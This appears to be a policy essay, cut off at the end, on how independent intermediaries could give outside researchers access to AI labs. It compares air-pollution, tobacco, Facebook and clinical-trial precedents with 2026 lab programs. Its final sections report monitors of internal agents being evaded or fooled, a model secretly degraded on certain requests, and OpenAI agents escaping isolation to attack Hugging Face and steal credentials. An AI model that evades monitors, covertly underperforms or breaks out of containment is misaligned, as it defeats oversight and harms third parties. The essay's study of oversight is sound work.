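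The Harvard Six Cities Study followed 8,111 adults in the American Northeast and Midwest for 14 to 16 years, starting in the mid-1970s. In 1993 the study reported that death rates were 26 percent higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted, and that fine particles were closely linked to the difference. A 1995 study of American Cancer Society records on 552,138 adults in 154 cities reported a difference of 17 percent. The EPA relied on both studies when it set the first national limits on fine particles in 1997.

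The EPA expected compliance to cost $6 billion to $8 billion, and industry spokesmen talked of hundreds of billions. Manufacturers, members of Congress and some governors demanded the raw data, and the Harvard Gazette (1999) described the petroleum industry as particularly insistent. When the epidemiologist Douglas Dockery went to testify in Washington, he met people in white lab coats carrying signs that read, "Harvard, release the data!" They worked for an industry-backed group called Citizens for a Sound Economy.

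Harvard refused, partly because it had promised participants to keep their medical information private. James Ware, then acting dean of the Harvard School of Public Health, also recalled in the school's *Prevailing winds* (2012) that nobody relished "a hostile group combing through your data". AI labs have similarly mixed motives, and an outsider can't easily tell which one is behind a refusal.

At the end of January 1997 the EPA wrote to the researchers to encourage "reasonable accommodations" with other scientists. In April Ware asked HEI to reanalyze the study and offered it the data. The American Cancer Society later did the same. By then the researchers' realistic alternative was a continuing fight with Congress and perhaps a forced release of the data, so an intermediary looked attractive. A lab that refuses outside researchers today seldom faces that kind of pressure.

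### How the independent team got in

HEI put several layers between its sponsors and the data. In June 1997 its board appointed a nine-member expert panel to oversee the project. The board excluded anyone who had worked on either study. It allowed scientists who had spoken publicly about the proposed limits, but considered the content and tone of their comments. The groups with the most at stake could influence the questions through a separate advisory board, whose technical experts from industry, government, universities and nongovernmental organizations commented on the plan and early progress but did not run the analysis.

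Thirteen teams from the United States, Canada and Europe applied. The panel ranked them on skill and on their ability to bring a critical eye, then checked the best for conflicts of interest: research meant to support a position on the limits, close ties to the original investigators or their universities, and authorship of the EPA's scientific review of particles. The panel chose a Canadian team under Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa, and HEI's board approved the choice in November.

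The terms of access took another four months. In March 1998 HEI, the panel, the original investigators and Krewski's team signed a memorandum that divided the rights in detail:

- The original investigators kept ownership of their data, and nobody outside the agreement could see it without their written consent.
- Krewski's team owned what it produced, apart from copies of the original data.
- HEI could use the original data for the project and could show the team's data to its reviewers under confidentiality agreements.
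- The team had to work in a dedicated secure computing facility and return or destroy its copies at the end.

The original investigators explained their work and answered questions, but took no part in the reanalysis. They could publish comments on the results but could not change them. They wrote afterward that they had entered the project with "considerable trepidation" because they did not know who the analysts would be or how far the analysis would go. Few AI labs have accepted that much uncertainty about an outside assessment.

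### What the reanalysis found

Krewski's team first audited a sample of the records and repeated the original calculations. It found a few errors in how the researchers had coded and included subjects, but none changed the results much. For the Six Cities Study, the team calculated a relative risk of 1.28, compared with the published 1.26. A relative risk of 1.28 means that mortality was 28 percent higher at the more polluted end of the range. For the Cancer Society study, the team calculated 1.18, compared with the published 1.17.

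The second stage tested whether the link held under other assumptions. The team added variables that the original analyses had left out, such as physical activity and marital status, and these made little difference. It then tried 20 characteristics of the cities, from income to water hardness. Most of these also had little effect, but the link weakened when the team accounted for population change or for sulfur dioxide, another pollutant from burning fuel.

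Geography was a harder problem because neighboring cities share weather, industry and pollution, so 154 cities aren't 154 independent pieces of evidence. After the team corrected for this, the association between particles and deaths was smaller but still there. The team also found that the association was stronger among people who had not finished high school, which nobody had noticed before. The team concluded that more than one pollutant was probably responsible. HEI's reviewers agreed, and added that no single study of this kind can prove that air pollution causes deaths.

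The original investigators welcomed the confirmation but disliked parts of the method. They wrote that the reanalysis looked at times like an attempt "to bludgeon the data until they succumbed". Their statistical point was sound, because an analyst who runs 20 independent tests at the usual 5 percent threshold has about a 64 percent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of at least one false alarm. They were surprised that the results held up as well as they did. They put the cost at about $1 million and argued that such reanalyses should stay rare.

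### How both sides took it

Supporters of the limits claimed victory before HEI had published its full report. Truckinginfo's *New Diesel Research Said to Vindicate EPA* reported that the American Lung Association had declared the EPA vindicated by research presented at an HEI conference. The full report came out three months later, and Harvard's school of public health still called it "a huge win" in 2012.

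Opponents were unmoved. Steven Milloy, who ran the website Junkscience.com, argued in Fox News' *The EPA's Secret Science* that a team with the same data and methods was bound to get the same answer. Cancer Society volunteers had gathered that data from friends and neighbors, and the researchers could not account for diet or genetics. Milloy was right that a reanalysis can't supply facts that nobody collected, but he gave too little weight to the second stage, in which the team changed the methods a great deal. He also complained that HEI had finished three years after the EPA issued its rule. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Debate over Clean Air* (2001) still disputed that fine particles were a serious threat.

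The reanalysis also did not end demands for the data. In 1998 Congress had passed the Shelby Amendment, which opened data from federally funded research to freedom-of-information requests. John Graham, a Harvard risk analyst and a critic of the EPA's rule-making, approved of the decision to bring in HEI, but 15 years later he still wanted the data made public. In 2013 a House committee subpoenaed the data, according to Physics Today's *Congressional committee subpoenas EPA for pollution study data* (2013).

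HEI was able to answer whether the published numbers were honestly reported and robust. Critics who had accused Harvard of hiding something then had to turn to other arguments. HEI's answer didn't end the political fight, and it's hard to see how any intermediary could have.

HEI also kept its sponsors, even though the result was unwelcome to industries that had to cut pollution, including carmakers. That is better evidence for its design than praise. Two years later, a correction favored those industries. The Los Angeles Times (2002) reported that scientists working for HEI had corrected one of their own studies and halved its estimate of how much daily deaths rise with particle levels, from 0.4 to 0.2 percent for each 10 micrograms. In its 2025 summary, the Health Effects Institute's *New Report on Air Quality Trends* still acknowledges sponsors in both government and industry. But this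 was a weaker test than it looks, because half of HEI's core budget came from a different industry, not from the oil companies that had pressed hardest for the data.

### The tobacco industry's research council

A generation before HEI, cigarette companies had also set up a research body and promised it would be independent. In January 1954, soon after newspapers reported that tobacco tar caused tumors in mice, the companies ran advertisements in some 400 newspapers to announce what later became the Council for Tobacco Research. They promised a director "of unimpeachable integrity and national repute" and a board of scientific advisers with no interest in the cigarette business. The first director, the geneticist Clarence Cook Little, had been president of the University of Michigan. The advisers awarded grants to researchers at respected universities, who could publish their results.

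The council's bias lay mostly in which questions it chose to fund. Much of the money went to basic research on the origins of disease, which was often good science but could do little to show whether smoking killed people. The companies could then cite the council as proof that they were still looking into the matter. Their lawyers also selected "special projects" that bypassed the scientific advisers, some of them intended to find friendly witnesses for lawsuits. A federal judge, Gladys Kessler, set out this history in 2006 when she ruled that the companies had defrauded the public. The council had already closed under the companies' 1998 settlement with the states.

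| | Health Effects Institute | Council for Tobacco Research |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Half from the EPA, half from the motor industry | All from cigarette companies |
| Who chose the leaders | Both sponsors had to approve board members | The companies |
| Who chose the studies | A research committee, after it consulted both sponsors | Scientific advisers for ordinary grants, company lawyers for special projects |
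| Check on results | A separate review committee, which published its critique | Ordinary journal review |
| Public positions | None on policy | Its officials disputed that smoking had been proved to cause cancer |

Both bodies had eminent scientists, competitive grants and freedom to publish, so these features can't prove that an AI intermediary is independent. The tobacco council had no second sponsor with the power and the motive to object. A health agency that paid half the bill would soon have asked why so little of the research was about smoking. Two cases are too few to show how much of the difference was due to structure, especially since sponsors who want protection from criticism will choose a structure that provides it. The cigarette companies founded their council on the advice of a public relations firm.

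Including government officials in industry-funded reviews is a weaker remedy than having government pay for the reviews. The Center for Public Integrity (2014) investigated TERA, a chemical safety review firm favored by industry. Its founder, a toxicologist who had spent 15 years at the EPA, describes it as independent and says it brings together scientists from government, universities and companies. The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, objects that officials in such industry-sponsored efforts are usually a small minority among scientists who depend on chemical manufacturers. TERA had room to grow because the EPA had evaluated only 558 of the 84,000 chemicals on the market. When public bodies lack the capacity to do reviews, others will do them, and industry is the most likely customer.

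### Who pays for scrutiny of AI

No AI intermediary has, as HEI does, two opposed sponsors and a board that both sponsors must approve. Funding comes from four main sources, each with its own weakness.

Philanthropy is the funding source most distant from the labs. The evaluator METR relies on donations, including a large grant through the Audacious Project, a donor group organized by TED, the conference organization. But donors in this field are few, can lose interest, and sometimes have stakes in the labs. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long supported AI safety groups, also led Anthropic's first large investment round. That doesn't show that he has influenced anyone's findings, but an intermediary that screens its researchers for conflicts of interest should apply the same rules to its donors.

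The AI Safety Fund combines philanthropic and company money. The Frontier Model Forum, the labs' industry body, announced it in October 2023 with more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic donors, including Tallinn. It makes grants to outside researchers for work such as testing models for dangerous capabilities. At first a separate nonprofit, the Meridian Institute, administered the money with advice from a committee that included independent experts and people from AI companies. Meridian then closed, and the Forum took over the fund in 2025.

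That leaves the fund structurally closer to the tobacco council than to HEI. The labs supply part of the money and their association runs the program, while no public agency or body of researchers can veto its leaders. Nothing suggests that the labs have used the fund as the cigarette companies used theirs. But its choice of questions deserves watching, because a grant program could support excellent work on biological weapons for years and never pay anyone to examine how a lab monitors its own staff's use of unreleased models. The fund is also small compared with HEI, which originally received $6 million a year, or more than $20 million in today's money.

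Governments can pay more and don't need the labs' money. Britain put £100 million into the task force that became its AI Security Institute. But a state-funded body still depends on a single payer, and the closure of the US Office of Technology Assessment shows how quickly a new legislative majority can end such a body. A government that hopes to attract AI companies may also be less neutral than it looks.

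Fees from labs are the most reliable source of funding, since the labs have the money and, under laws such as Illinois's, some will have to buy audits. They also create the clearest conflict of interest. Esther Duflo and three colleagues studied a similar conflict in a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, published in 2013. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who checked their pollution, and the auditors systematically reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had others recheck some of the readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

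The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the payment alone mattered, but it suggests that company funding is tolerable if the company neither picks the auditor nor controls the fee. HEI works on the same principle. Carmakers provide half its funding, but an investigator who wants another contract has to satisfy HEI's committees and board, not the carmakers.

### Evaluators that refuse fees

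Evaluators who deal directly with a lab have no such buffer, and some protect themselves by refusing payment. METR has traditionally taken no money from labs for its evaluations, though it has accepted free model access and computing credits. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by the nonprofit research lab Transluce, sets out similar terms for six weeks of work inside OpenAI that began in early December 2026. Neither Transluce nor its staff accept payment for the work, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices, infrastructure and desks.

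Goodfire, another of the four organizations in OpenAI's pilot, sells tools for analyzing the internals of AI models. Its researchers will use its own platform at OpenAI, mainly to give OpenAI's staff findings they can act on, though it will also publish some of what it learns. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this "seems a lot like Goodfire doing contract work". He also cites a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. A firm that can refuse that much money may be hard to pressure. But a possible customer or buyer is hard to assess independently, so Goodfire's work is better read as expert help to OpenAI unless there is evidence otherwise.

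Refusing a fee removes one reason to go easy on a lab and leaves others in place. Suppose an evaluator is deciding whether to soften a damaging report. Let *A* be the value of future access to the lab's models, *F* the value of future fees, and *d* the amount by which a harsh report lowers the chance that the lab invites the evaluator back. Let *r* be what the evaluator's reputation would suffer from a soft report. A purely self-interested evaluator softens the report if

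d(A + F) > r

For example, if d = 0.4, A = 10 and F = 5, the temptation is 6 with the fee and 4 without it. If *r* is 5, refusing the fee keeps the evaluator honest. But if *r* is only 3, perhaps because the public is unlikely to find out, the evaluator softens the report even without the fee. No fee policy can bring the temptation to zero while access is valuable and the lab decides who returns.

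Free computing also belongs on the left-hand side, but it should count for less than the same amount of money, because an evaluator can't pay salaries with it and much of it is useful only for testing the lab's own model. If future computing is worth 3 to the evaluator, the temptation rises from 4 to 5.2, which would be enough to switch the first case back. Free computing may have a larger effect on what the evaluator can examine. Whoever sets the allowance decides how many long or repeated experiments are possible, and an evaluator who runs out will report that it found nothing in the tests it had enough computing to run.

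Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but they haven't settled the details. The pilot ends in mid-January, so Transluce will probably be writing up its first findings while it negotiates the terms of the next assessment. OpenAI also approves each Transluce staff member who is given access, based on security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, and it decides on any request for more access during the pilot. HEI's sponsors approved its directors, but Harvard's researchers had no say over who examined their data.

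Transluce has some protection. It will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions, which makes a quiet compromise riskier for its reputation. OpenAI also gains little from an assessor whom nobody believes. There is no direct evidence that free computing or the hope of further access has changed any AI evaluator's findings. Such evidence would be hard to get, because readers see only the published wording and only the evaluator knows whether an earlier draft was more critical.

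The set of evaluators can become biased even if every one of them is honest. Suppose that ten organizations evaluate a lab, some more critical than others, and each year the lab renews its agreements with the ones it found easiest to work with. After a few years, the remaining evaluators will be less critical on average than the original ten, even though none of them has changed its standards. A conflict-of-interest policy can't prevent this, because it governs only the evaluators' conduct.

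A longer commitment would help more. If a lab agreed in advance to several years of access that it could end only for a breach of security or confidentiality, it couldn't drop an evaluator over a harsh report, and *d* would fall close to zero. The lab would then need some other assurance that it hadn't committed to an incompetent evaluator. HEI's sponsors get theirs from a board they both approved and from a second committee that publishes its criticism of the first committee's studies. Computing could come from a common pool to which all the labs contribute, with the intermediary deciding each evaluator's share, so that no evaluator has to ask the company it is assessing for enough machine time.

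## Who decides which researchers are admitted

An intermediary that hands out computing time has to choose who gets it. The labs now mostly make that choice themselves. Two companies in other industries gave outsiders part of the decision. Facebook let academics pick the researchers who would study its data, and Johnson & Johnson let a team at Yale University decide who could analyze its clinical trial records.

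A hypothetical application helps compare the arrangements. A lecturer and a doctoral student at a small university want to know whether a frontier model underperforms on purpose when it recognizes a test of dangerous abilities. They need about $5,000 worth of queries, a version of the model without refusal training, and access to the model's written reasoning. They have published little, and a positive result would embarrass the lab that built the model.

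### Applying to the lab

The pair might start with OpenAI's Researcher Access Program. According to the *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, the program is open to people at universities and other research organizations, and to nonprofits that do research, in countries where OpenAI offers its API. The company is especially interested in applicants with little money. It gives researchers up to $1,000 in credits to spend over 12 months on publicly available models. The credits would pay for a fifth of the pair's queries but wouldn't give them access to the version they need.

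OpenAI reviews applications every three months. Applicants who just miss one review wait about three months for the next, and successful applicants wait another four to six weeks for their credits. Reviewers check that the applicant is genuine and that the proposal fits the program's research priorities, but OpenAI lists different priorities in different places. Its grants page includes interpretability and robustness among its areas of interest, while the *Researcher Access Program application* omits both and adds economic impacts and human-AI interaction. Researchers can appeal if OpenAI warns them or suspends their accounts, but the company describes no appeal for a rejected proposal.

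Anthropic has supported outside researchers in selected cases since 2022, before it sold its model Claude, according to its *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI*. Its External Researcher Access Program gives free API credits for safety and alignment research but does not cover unreleased or experimental models. According to Anthropic's *How can I access the Claude API for alignment research purposes*, applicants in 2024 had to send only their institution and role, any online profiles, two or three sentences about their plan, and links to their most relevant alignment research. Anthropic promised to contact them within a few business days. The form is quick to complete, but the lab learns more from it about an applicant's record than about the proposal, which would count against doctoral students with short records.

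Both companies also support scientists who want to use a model as a research tool rather than study the model itself. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* is for faculty and postdoctoral researchers who have published in the past three years. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* gives the limit for its AI for Science program as $50,000 in credits per project, although an Anthropic help page still lists $20,000.

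| Program | Purpose | What it offers | How researchers get in |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Researcher Access Program | Study of AI's risks, responsible use and social effects | Up to $1,000 in credits for public models | Application, which OpenAI reviews quarterly |
| Anthropic External Researcher Access Program | Safety and alignment research | Credits for public models | Application to Anthropic |
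| Anthropic AI for Science | Use of Claude in science, especially biology | Up to $50,000 in credits for public models | Application, which Anthropic reviews monthly |
| OpenAI external testing | Assessment of frontier models, often before release | Unreleased versions, some with fewer safeguards; pay or credits | Invitation |

Under the rules of its AI for Science program, Anthropic promises an "objective evaluation" of each application but chooses the winners "in its sole discretion", and its decisions are final. It does not reply individually to rejected applicants. That may be reasonable for a free program with many applicants. But if a lab did the same for research into its own faults, rejected applicants would be unable to tell whether their proposals were weak or unwelcome.

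Receiving credits doesn't give researchers permission for their research. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids users to intentionally bypass a model's guardrails without prior authorization. It mentions separate programs through which security and life-science researchers can apply for adjusted safeguards. OpenAI lists misuse and "red teaming" (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) among the topics it wants to support, but holds grantees to its ordinary usage policies. A team with a grant to study jailbreaks could therefore lose its account for attempting them.

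### Testing by invitation

OpenAI does give some outsiders the access the lecturer and the student need. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how the company works with outside assessors. Before releasing GPT-5, for instance, OpenAI gave biosecurity and cybersecurity testers versions with and without safeguards. It also let several other organizations read the model's reasoning directly, which allowed them to look for sandbagging, the behavior the pair want to study.

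OpenAI invites the assessors for all three kinds of work its policy covers, and it describes no way to apply. In the first kind, outside organizations run their own tests on early versions of a model. In the second, outsiders review OpenAI's methods, as they did when the company trained its open-weight model gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible in order to estimate the worst case. OpenAI thought few outsiders had the equipment or expertise to repeat that experiment, so it asked reviewers to criticize the experiment and recorded which recommendations it adopted. In the third, subject experts try realistic tasks and rate how much a model would help a novice.

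Assessors invited by OpenAI sign confidentiality agreements. OpenAI offers all of them payment or credits regardless of the results, and some decline. It has also published excerpts from its contracts, which is more than most companies do. Under these terms, assessors may use their work for noncommercial research, but OpenAI must approve any publication in writing. Confidential information includes the outputs of any model version that the public cannot use on the proposed publication date, and anything the assessor discovers by using that version.

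OpenAI is unlikely ever to release a version that answers every harmful request, so under this wording the pair might always need permission to report their main result. Another excerpt, however, ends confidentiality after two years for anything that is not a trade secret. The agreement's terms are also confidential, so assessors can't publish their contract to explain a gap in a report.

These arrangements have changed less since 2024 than the models have. Harrington and Vermeulen mapped six developers that year and found that four offered subsidized API access and that the selection processes were "somewhat unclear". Three of the six involved outsiders in tests before release, mostly on risks the companies already considered priorities. OpenAI's review took four to six weeks at the time, so its current quarterly schedule is worse for researchers who need access quickly.

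*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) raised the concern that companies favor researchers who share their values, and Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* described researchers who had to either wait for unresponsive access programs or risk losing their accounts. It is hard to know how common favoritism is because a list of funded projects omits the applicants who were turned away. Labs could partly answer this with little effort by publishing the number of applications and acceptances for each topic.

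A lab has some claim to decide who is admitted because it pays for the credits and knows its own risks, and some screening for fraud is unavoidable. Its selection also need not favor the well connected. For its 2026 safety fellowship, for example, OpenAI prioritizes research ability and judgment over credentials, though fellows get no access to its internal systems.

A lab can fund research without choosing who receives the support. In the pilot of the National AI Research Resource, the US National Science Foundation chooses among applicants and distributes access and computing that companies have donated. OpenAI gave $1.25 million in credits for work on safety, evaluations and social effects, enough for 1,250 grants of the size it now awards directly. But the companies first decide which subjects their donations will support, and Anthropic ruled out evaluations of Claude.

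### Facebook and the divided commission

Social Science One was designed to take the choice of subjects away from Facebook as well. Facebook announced the project on April 9, 2018, about three weeks after newspapers reported that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. An academic had collected the data through a personality quiz. Facebook now had equally strong reasons to look open and to be careful about which academics it let in.

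A company will show outsiders its confidential information only if it can control what they publish, and academics can't accept such control. Gary King, a political scientist at Harvard, and Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, addressed this conflict in their design by dividing the work between two groups of academics. A commission of senior academics would sign confidentiality agreements, learn what data Facebook held and decide which of it would be useful. In exchange, its members would give up the right to publish research based on what they had seen. Other academics would then compete for the chosen data, and Facebook could not review their papers before publication.

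Outside researchers can't ask for data they don't know exists, and a company has no reason to mention its most awkward records. An ordinary grant program doesn't solve this problem, but the commission's members could look for such data on the researchers' behalf. They had little reason to leak secrets, because their standing with both sides depended on discretion. Their main way to enforce the deal was to tell the public if Facebook broke its word.

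The Social Science Research Council, a nonprofit, ran the peer review, and Facebook had no part in choosing the winners. Eight charitable foundations with different political leanings paid for the research, so the researchers didn't depend on Facebook for money.

Under this design, the lecturer and the student would submit their proposal to other academics. Reviewers might still mark them down for a limited record, but the chance of embarrassing the company would not count against them. They would then have to wait for the company to hand over what it had promised.

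### Twenty months for one dataset

King and Persily expected the data to take about two months. The call for proposals went out in July 2018. On April 29, 2019, the organizers announced the first winners, more than 60 researchers from 30 institutions in 11 countries. The main dataset, on how people viewed and shared web links on Facebook, still wasn't ready.

On August 27, 2019, the foundations gave Facebook until September 30 to deliver the full dataset. Facebook released some data but missed the deadline, and the foundations began to wind down their program. In December, the co-chairs and the project's European advisers complained publicly that researchers still lacked the data they needed. Facebook released the full dataset on February 13, 2020, after 20 months of work. It described 38 million links that people had shared publicly roughly 100 or more times between January 2017 and July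 2019, and contained more than 10 trillion numbers.

Much of the delay came from work on privacy. Facebook used differential privacy, a method that adds random noise to each count so that nobody can tell whether a particular person's action is included. The noise matters less as counts grow. Suppose it typically shifts a count by 2,000. A count of 50 views for a link in one age group would then be unusable. If a researcher adds up 10,000 such counts, the true total is 500,000 and the errors partly cancel, leaving a typical error of about 200,000 (2,000 × √10,000). That may be accurate enough to detect a large pattern across many links, but not a rare one.

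Facebook had good reason to be careful, since the Federal Trade Commission had fined it $5 billion in July 2019 over its handling of users' privacy. But outsiders couldn't tell how much of the delay came from legal and engineering problems and how much from reluctance. The academic commission could complain, but it could not extract the data or set the company a binding deadline. The foundations had even less leverage, because withdrawing their money hurt the researchers more than it hurt Facebook.

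The release also contained a serious error, which came to light in September 2021. Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino in Italy, noticed that the data did not match Facebook's August report on its most widely viewed content. Facebook had left out about half of its American users, those whose activity gave no clear sign of their politics. Any study of political polarization that used the American figures had therefore missed the least political half of users. Facebook apologized and began correcting the data.

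A doctoral student admitted in Social Science One's first round would have waited more than nine months for the full dataset, and another 19 months to learn that the American part was wrong. In the air pollution reanalysis, Krewski's team first checked a sample of the data against the original records. Social Science One's researchers couldn't do this, and Giglietto found the mistake only because Facebook happened to publish a second set of figures. Choosing the researchers therefore doesn't solve the problem of hidden information if the intermediary can't audit what the company sends them.

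### A smaller circle at Anthropic

After Social Science One, Facebook's 2020 election studies relied on a small team of academics who worked with Facebook staff. Anthropic also began with a few chosen partners when it opened its usage data to outsiders. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which METR and groups at Stanford and Oxford each studied about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic chose them for their expertise and because it already had relationships with them, according to its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026).

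The process was much faster than Facebook's. The partnerships began in February 2026, the conversations came from April and May, and Anthropic published early results in August. Each group wrote its own questions, which Claude answered for every conversation. The researchers saw only the grouped answers, not the conversations. They were free to publish findings that Anthropic disliked, but the company could review their work on four grounds: users' privacy, information that could help people break its usage rules, confidential information and accuracy.

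Anthropic's own team had the final say on which results to hand over. In each study, it altered or removed between 1.8 and 3.3 percent of the groups of open-ended answers, which is a low rate. It told the researchers why, which makes the changes easier to judge. The company says it removed descriptions of how users got around safeguards but shared most evidence of misuse. It is unclear whether a less familiar partner would have asked harder questions.

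The pilot also had a data problem similar to Facebook's. Because researchers couldn't read the conversations, they had trouble telling when a badly worded question had produced misleading answers. Anthropic let them practice on a public collection of chats, but those contained more casual and creative use than Claude's own traffic, so some questions that worked in practice failed on the real data. Anthropic withheld all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that the wording had misled Claude. It has since released the grouped data from all three studies, so others can examine the analysis but not the underlying conversations.

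Anthropic found the pilot slow and expensive to run, and is now asking other researchers to register their interest. It could settle problems informally with three trusted partners. If it opens the program to researchers it does not know, it will need rules for choosing among them and someone to apply those rules.

### Yale's authority over trial data

The Yale Open Data Access (YODA) project took over the decision about which researchers could use clinical trial data. Its first partner was Medtronic, a medical device company. Critics had accused researchers funded by Medtronic of understating the harms of its bone-growth product for spinal surgery. Medtronic gave Yale the data from its trials of the product, and Yale commissioned two independent teams to analyze them. In 2013 both teams reported that the product had little or no meaningful advantage for patients over a bone graft.

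In January 2014 Johnson & Johnson went further. It agreed to let Yale decide who could use data from its drug trials, and later added trials of medical devices. The company pays for the project through a grant to Yale, but Yale's decision on a request is final. It works through each request in several steps:

- The applicants describe their question and methods, list the trials they need and disclose conflicts of interest. They must promise not to use the data for lawsuits or commercial purposes.
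- Yale checks that the proposal is complete.
- The company reports whether it holds the data and can remove details that identify patients. It may raise concerns, but Yale decides what to do about them.
- Yale judges whether the study has a clear scientific purpose and whether the data can answer the question. It can call in outside reviewers if it is unsure.
- The applicants sign a data use agreement, and usually work on a secure platform from which they can't download patients' records.

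Approved researchers must make their results public and send the company a copy of the manuscript, but the company can't block publication. Yale also posts approved proposals on its website, so readers can compare a team's reported results with its original plan.

The lecturer and the student would do well under these rules. Yale doesn't rank proposals against each other, so a little-known team with a sound plan isn't competing with a famous one. Johnson & Johnson could point out a practical obstacle, but disliking the research question would not be a valid reason to object.

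Yale has approved the large majority of requests, and most of the others lapsed or were withdrawn. This is encouraging, but people who expect rejection may never apply, and a reviewer who approves nearly everything may require little of applicants. Better evidence is that researchers have used the data for purposes the company never planned, and dozens of papers have followed. In one, published in *Science* in 2024, Adam Chekroud and colleagues used five trials of antipsychotic drugs to test whether machine learning could predict which patients would improve. Their models did well within the trial they were trained on, but no better than chance on patients from other trials.

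Johnson & Johnson still holds the original records, prepares the data and funds the team that judges the requests, and it could presumably let the agreement end. But it gave up the decision on requests, so it can no longer refuse a particular researcher because of what that researcher might find. Labs keep that power under every access program described above, and it is the power outsiders have most reason to distrust.

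### Where a live model differs

An AI lab could easily copy Yale's procedure, but it might not work for AI models. Drug regulators have usually examined a trial before an academic asks to reanalyze it, so the company already has some idea of what the data contain. Nobody has examined a new model as thoroughly. A lab that let an outsider decide which researchers to admit would therefore be taking a larger risk than Johnson & Johnson did, because it couldn't predict what the researchers would find.

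The main danger with trial data is that someone identifies a patient, and Yale can reduce that risk by removing names and keeping the records on a secure platform. But with a model that never refuses, a malicious researcher could do harm simply by asking for help with a weapon and writing down the answer. Reviewers would have to judge the people as well as the proposal, and they might need threat information that only the lab or a government has. This is the best argument for leaving a lab some power to object.

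A lab's veto over which researchers are admitted can be limited, because most safety research doesn't need the most dangerous version of a model. A study of how often a public model flatters its users, for example, creates little extra risk. An intermediary could decide such cases alone and reserve heavier checks for research on unreleased models or models with safeguards missing. The lab would then have to tie any objection to a named security risk.

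A lab can also alter a model in the middle of a study, whereas data from a finished trial stay the same. In June 2026 users discovered that Anthropic had designed Claude Fable 5 to become less effective, without telling them, when it detected requests aimed at developing frontier language models. After an outcry, the company apologized and began visibly sending flagged requests to an older model instead, as the programmer Simon Willison (2026) recorded on his blog. Even an admitted researcher could have mistaken the hidden limit for the model's real ability. An access agreement for a live model therefore has to name the version and require notice of any change, which a data use agreement for a finished trial doesn't need to do.

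A government can also cut off researchers' access. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone, and the ban lasted for weeks. According to ERP Today's *Anthropic’s Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules*, the company said the government had acted after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. No intermediary could have prevented the suspension by choosing its own researchers well.

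An AI intermediary would also have to rank its applicants, because each additional study of a model uses computing and staff time. Yale doesn't have this problem because once Johnson & Johnson has prepared a trial's records, another team can use them for little extra money, so good proposals need not be rejected for lack of capacity. Any ranking invites complaints about favoritism. The intermediary could set aside part of its computing for small or new teams and choose by lottery among proposals that pass a basic review, which would be fairer to the lecturer and the student than ranking applicants by publication record.

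Time may be the biggest difference. Chekroud and colleagues could learn something new from trials that had ended years earlier, but a finding about a model loses much of its practical value when the lab replaces that model. Suppose that a lab releases a new model every six months and a study takes two months. If admission takes four and a half months, as it can at OpenAI, the lab will replace the model before the study ends. If admission takes two weeks, the researchers can finish three and a half months before the model is replaced, while the lab still has a reason to fix what they found.

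A Yale-style review could meet that schedule only if most of the work happened in advance. The intermediary could check researchers' identity, security practices and conflicts of interest once and renew that approval every year or two, whereas European regulators vet researchers for each project that uses data from large online platforms. For each new model, the intermediary would then have to review only the research question and the level of access. The lab could have five working days to raise a security objection, and the intermediary would decide whether it was valid. If the lab didn't respond, access would go ahead, so that a lab that had given up its veto couldn't block access by staying silent.

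## Outside assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

Credits, invited tests and prepared datasets all keep researchers outside the company. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI also began letting a few outsiders work in their offices, using company computers and some of the systems employees use. These embedded assessments started in March with one visitor, who stayed three weeks. By December a METR team had something close to employee access at Anthropic, and OpenAI had signed agreements with four organizations.

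### One visitor in March

METR had worked with Anthropic before, publishing reviews of two of the company's sabotage risk reports in October 2025 and March 2026. The reports dealt with the danger that Anthropic's own models might undermine its work. A reviewer can find weak reasoning in such a report, but has to trust much of the company's description of its systems.

In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic testing part of the system that monitors its internal AI agents. Agents are models that carry out tasks over many steps, running code and using other tools. Monitors, many of them also AI models, search the agents' activity for signs of harm. The employee found several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about. Some activity escaped monitoring, and some monitors were too easy to fool, according to the September paper on embedded assessments by Charnock and colleagues.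 METR called one flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. An evaluator who tested the model through an interface could not have found it, because it was in the company's software, not the model.

The pilot was small, at about 15 working days, and covered only some of the monitoring. Plans for a follow-up visit were tentative. In its account, METR mentions no test of what happened after a monitor raised a flag, such as whether and how soon a person reviewed it.

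At about the same time, METR assessed four companies together for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and answered a detailed questionnaire about what the models could do and how staff used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one. It designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals, whether or not a company was about to release a model.

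### The Hugging Face incident

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the campaign Not For Private Gain (2026), OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate, and around 700 joined the attack. They stole internal credentials, copied several private code repositories and compromised part of OpenAI's research infrastructure.

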